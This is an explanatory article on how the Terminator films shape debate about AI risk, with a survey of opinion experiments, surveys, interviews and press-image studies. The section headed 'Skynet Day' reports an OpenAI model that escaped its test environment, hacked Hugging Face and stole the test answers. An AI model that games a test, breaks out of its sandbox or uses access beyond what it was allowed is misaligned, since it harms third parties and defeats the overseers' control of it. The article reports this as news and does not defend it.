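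Skluug concedes other differences, including that the time travel is absurd and that the war is too even, because a real superintelligence would hardly leave humanity a fighting chance. Skluug thinks this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator". Some researchers also expect a catastrophe involving many AI systems rather than a single Skynet. Dylan Matthews of Vox used two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that an AI disaster would be creepier than the films. Matthews thought the AIs in these scenarios sought "influence" in the sense of persuasion. Christiano later explained that he meant control over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, so part of the contrast with *Terminator* came from a misunderstanding.

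Skluug also argues that advocates who deny the likeness and then describe machines wiping out humanity will seem confused or evasive, and that they give up a story everyone knows. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped to build support for defence against asteroids, though he was not optimistic that other causes could repeat this.

His doubt seems justified. An asteroid film shows viewers roughly the right remedy, which is to find the asteroid and stop it. Cameron's films suggest keeping computers away from nuclear weapons, which would do little about a dangerous system that nobody had armed. *Terminator 3*, in which Skynet has to use deception to gain control of the missiles, would have supported skluug's argument better than the two films the post relies on.

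Other researchers complain that the films make people take the subject too seriously. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist, built a chapter of his book *The Road to Conscious Machines* around "the Terminator narrative of AI". In a passage the BBC quotes, he says that it makes people worry about things "that we probably don't need to fret about" and draws attention away from problems that deserve it. The BBC mentions unemployment, disinformation and autonomous weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* similarly argues that defence officials' talk of Terminators may hide duller military uses of AI, such as processing data and supporting decisions. Tegmark had also called the Terminator a distraction, but one of his institute's grants was for keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values, a problem Wooldridge would probably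 say we don't need to worry about.

Russell's meeting with the official supports Wooldridge's point about attention, because it shows how talk of Skynet can displace discussion of a weapon that engineers already know how to build. But a far-fetched film about a danger is not evidence that the danger is small, and present harms do not make a later catastrophe less likely. Eden complains that critics often attack film plots and attribute them to researchers who have carefully rejected them. Journalists encourage this. In Popular Science's *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You*, the writer wondered whether people who promote robot news with predictions of slaughter believe any of it.

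### "Skynet Day" and Cameron's warnings

*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains how an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off, and the model broke in to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the model was its own.

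In an Associated Press article, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) described "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July, when the news was spreading. They quoted nobody who used the phrase, so it is unclear how far it had caught on, although a reprint in The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, was headlined *'Skynet Day'* (2026). The news caused genuine alarm. Logan Graham, who runs an Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, told his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident." Others took the incident as a sign that companies needed better defences.

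Kellman and Bahr explain the name using the plot of Cameron's films, and add that this Skynet "is not at hand." This version is a common choice. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) counts six films and a television series, then describes an all-powerful military AI that turns the nuclear arsenal on humanity. But OpenAI's model had no missiles, and Willison's account doesn't suggest that it regarded anyone as a threat. The model's escape over the internet is more like Skynet's in *Terminator 3*.

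Even in that film, the AI's motive differs from the model's. The model's goal was to do well on a test, and it found a way to do so that its makers had not foreseen. This is much closer to the danger that Dafoe and Russell described ten years earlier. The incident also makes it harder to argue that loss of control happens only in films, although stealing test answers is far less serious than causing human extinction.

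Cameron's warnings have been mainly about weapons. "I think the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger," he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV in 2023, adding that it leaves "no ability to de-escalate." In a video the next year he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing". The danger he describes is recognisably that of the 1984 film, in which Skynet gives nobody time to negotiate. Inventing Skynet does not make Cameron an authority on AI. The BBC notes that the first film contains the word "Skynet" only twice, and Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant it as a warning when he made the film. But his point about speed does not depend on the film, and Danzig made a similar one about the human operator who gets the decision too late.

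Kellman and Bahr discuss these warnings alongside Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. After the system became known, a Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived and had a pleasant name. Lavender narrows down lists of possible targets, one of the less dramatic uses of AI that the Bulletin had in mind. The Israeli military says that its analysts, together with senior officers, examine the targets independently. Calling the system Skynet leaves out these people and the question of how carefully they check the targets.

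## What studies show about the effect on opinion and press images

Researchers who have looked for effects of the films on public opinion have mostly found small ones or none, partly because it is hard to measure the influence of films that most people already know. Most people who argue about the films assume that they do affect what the public thinks, including Wooldridge, who regrets the effect, and skluug, who hopes to use it.

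### Experiments

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 1,936 American adults that included images of Skynet, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. All participants read a short definition of AI. They were randomly assigned to also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, that it could disrupt lives and "spell the end of humanity", both statements, or neither. They were also randomly assigned to see no pictures or one of three sets: an Amazon speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant; two real household robots; or the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the hostile AI of a Marvel film. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, for public funding of AI research, and for banning AI. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

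The pictures alone made no significant difference. The texts made a small one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read the warning, but neither group differed significantly from the people who read no statement, who averaged 2.50. The effect of a picture also depended on the text beside it. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful statement.

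Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what a picture of a Terminator implies about real AI until they read the text with it. This is plausible, since a Terminator can illustrate a warning or a joke about warnings. But the gap of 0.48 overstates Skynet's contribution, because the two groups also read different texts. It is also the widest gap among sixteen groups of about 120 people each. By a rough calculation, chance alone would usually produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest of that many groups. Chance is less likely to explain why the two best-matched combinations of picture and text had the highest and lowest scores, so there is probably a real effect, but the interaction between picture and text explains only about 1% of the variation in people's scores.

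Because the pictures were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence about their effect, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the films. Many participants, including those who saw no picture, must have known the Terminator for years, so the experiment tested a brief reminder. The result could have been the same even if the films had changed everybody's opinion in 1991. The design also cannot separate the effect of Skynet from that of Ultron, and the researchers measured opinion only immediately afterwards.

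Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether reminding people of films and series they had seen changed their opinion of autonomous weapons, and summarised the results for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of the weapons and which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample got the film questions first. Young and Carpenter also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the order of the questions nor the label had a significant effect overall. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that campaigners against the weapons were channelling a fear that people already had. She sympathised with the campaign, but two surveys with the same result are fair evidence that the name alone does not turn people against the weapons.

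The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and more opposed still if they were asked about films first. The effect of question order is the stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled the order but not how many films people had watched, and keen viewers may differ from other people in many ways. But this effect appeared in only one part of a sample of 1,000, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

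Young and Carpenter think Americans oppose these weapons mainly for reasons unrelated to films, and note that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. This is some evidence for that interpretation, though people do not always know where their fears came from.

### Surveys

Unlike a short experiment, a survey can cover what people have watched over many years. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analyses what the same 1,936 Americans said first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 35, less than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet. That was more than named any other fictional AI, but 45 named Amazon's Alexa and 554 mentioned robots. Some of the 554 may have been picturing a Terminator, so 35 is a minimum. People who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI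 than the rest.

In the survey, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers thought the country should do more to develop AI, against 55% of those who did not watch any, according to UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary from the researchers' university. The link between science fiction viewing and support for AI was no longer significant once Brewer and colleagues took account of gender, education, interest in technology news, trust in science and other differences. It is more likely that people who already like technology choose to watch films about it than that the films increase support for AI.

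About six months later the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again to see whether their views had changed. How much science fiction people watched did not predict any change on its own. Among people who followed technology news regularly, however, the model predicted a later score of 2.89 for frequent viewers and 2.30 for people who never watched the genre. Frequent viewers who often talked about technology with friends and family had a lower predicted score (1.77) than frequent viewers who never did (2.65). The researchers suspect that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, made hostile machines seem far-fetched, while people talking among themselves focused on the frightening ones. They had no record of the conversations, and these combined effects added less than 1% to the variation their model explained.

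In the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States about fifteen films, series and games, including the *Terminator* franchise (*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). Of the respondents, 35.1% called the franchise's portrayal of AI realistic and 48.5% called it unrealistic. *Terminator* had the highest share of the fifteen for negative portrayal, 34.7%, but slightly more respondents, 39.8%, called its portrayal a mixture of positive and negative, which is reasonable because Schwarzenegger plays both a killer and a protector in the series.

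People who thought that entertainment in general portrays AI realistically were also somewhat more likely to believe that AI could take over the world. In the published counts, 24% of them believed this, against 19% of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship, but on those counts alone a five-point gap could easily be chance. Even a large gap would not show that films cause the belief, because people who already expect a takeover will naturally find such films realistic. Respondents who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which gives little support to the idea that *Terminator* had frightened them.

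Before the survey, the same researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2* and a description of Skynet to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant called such a disaster realistic, but thought it would happen quite differently. This participant said that a system that was brilliant in one respect and stupid in another might destroy the world by accident while trying to "optimize some product." That is close to the danger Dafoe and Russell describe, and the participant raised it just after watching clips from the film that supposedly obscures it. However, one person's answer is weak evidence of public opinion, and some of the students came from the computer science department.

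In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. (Two of them also compared Cameron's films with US submissions to the UN talks.) They described four kinds of story about AI in war and asked which ones people knew and which had influenced them most. In every country, the most influential story was about smarter weapons that attack enemies and protect their makers. The story of a malevolent AI that overthrows its creators came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence.

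Respondents in all four countries readily connected the uprising story with *Terminator*. But when they wrote about their own worries, many described malfunctioning weapons or people using AI for bad purposes. Bode and colleagues concluded that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed." The respondents' worry about malfunctions is close to Danzig's.

In the same survey, 57% of respondents in India and 51% in the United States said that popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons. When asked to explain how, half of the Indians and 42% of the Americans said they did not know. Bode and her colleagues make no claim about causes, and these answers show why it is unwise to rely on people's own reports of what has influenced them.

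### Interviews

Interviews gave Vicsek and Pinter (2026) more time to find out what people mean when they mention these films. For *Envisioning AI futures*, they interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none studying science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021–2022 and 30 in 2024–2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. They asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the students expected. The separate question was useful because a person can describe a robot war vividly without believing in it.

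When the students tried to picture a disaster, the first image for many of them came from *Terminator*. Only 35 of the 1,936 Americans mentioned it, but they were asked what AI brought to mind. People may think of *Terminator* when they try to imagine AI going wrong, even if they seldom think of it otherwise.

About a third of the students used a film's title as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would know the rest. Some had never watched the film they named. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. This complicates any comparison between people who have seen the films and people who have not, because the second group may know the story too. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up without being asked. This supports the doubt about Young and Carpenter's respondents, who rarely gave films as a reason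 for their views.

Few of the students expected the story to come true. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two thought it highly realistic. Most thought it exaggerated problems that might arise in a milder form. They tended to put the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. A few disliked the gloom of the films so much that they had become more hopeful about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. Russell makes much the same complaint about defence officials.

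The students found good futures harder to describe than bad ones. Some could describe a war against the machines in some detail, but their good futures consisted of better healthcare or robots that did the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. That may be part of the explanation, but one student gave a simpler one, that a future in which everybody is satisfied has less drama. The interviews cannot show whether growing up with different films would have made good futures easier for the students to describe.

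The students in the second set of interviews relied less on films and more on their own experience of programs such as ChatGPT. They talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some thought the new programs made the films look exaggerated, while others found the films more believable because AI had advanced so fast. Each set had 30 students, so the interviews are better evidence of how people use *Terminator* than of how much its influence has declined.

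### Pictures in the press

Critics of AI coverage often complain that newspapers illustrate it with humanoid robots, some of them much like Terminators. For *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 pictures from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines, 150 from 2019 and the rest from the year after ChatGPT appeared. They listed the people and things in each picture. People made up 44% of the items in the first period and 45% in the second. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

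These are shares of the items listed, and one picture could contain several items. The researchers counted 67 robots in the 668 later pictures, so at most about one picture in ten showed a robot. Nearly all of these robots were humanoid. Articles about programs that generate text or images rarely had a picture of a robot.

Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*. They used a program to sort news pictures from the website AITopics into groups of similar images. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that robots were the most common type in that study and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Both studies may be right, because the AITopics pictures come from a different selection of news and from before ChatGPT, when robots were also more common in the German press. A program that sorts whole pictures into groups may also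 give different totals from people who list everything in each picture.

The results also differ less than they seem to because the people in the German pictures were usually the scientists, managers or artists whom the articles were about. Only 37% of the items in 2019, and 23% later, were attempts to show AI itself. If all the robots belong to that group, they made up about two fifths of it in 2019 and somewhat under a third later. Editors will probably use a photograph of an interesting person when they can, but may still choose a robot when they have to depict AI.

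Neither study reports how many of the robots looked like Terminators, and a count of pictures cannot show what readers thought of them. Bingaman's experiment suggests that their reactions would depend a good deal on the headline.

### The untested sequels

None of these studies separates the sequels from Cameron's first two films. Nader's survey asked about the whole franchise, and the discussion groups saw only *Terminator 2*. Brewer and his colleagues counted all mentions of the Terminator or Skynet together. The Skynet logo in Bingaman's experiment could have reminded people of any of the films. Vicsek and Pinter's students often did not say which film they meant, or had not seen any.

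Most of the studies also measure how far people support AI or oppose autonomous weapons, but the dispute over the films is largely about which danger viewers come to expect and which precautions they come to trust. An experiment could test this by showing two groups different scenes. One group would watch Schwarzenegger's Terminator explain in *Terminator 2* that Skynet attacked after its operators tried to switch it off. The other would watch General Brewster connect Skynet to the defence systems in *Terminator 3*. Both groups would then be asked whether keeping a human in charge would make a military AI safe. Viewers of *Terminator 3* have more reason to doubt that it would, but nobody knows whether they actually doubt it more.
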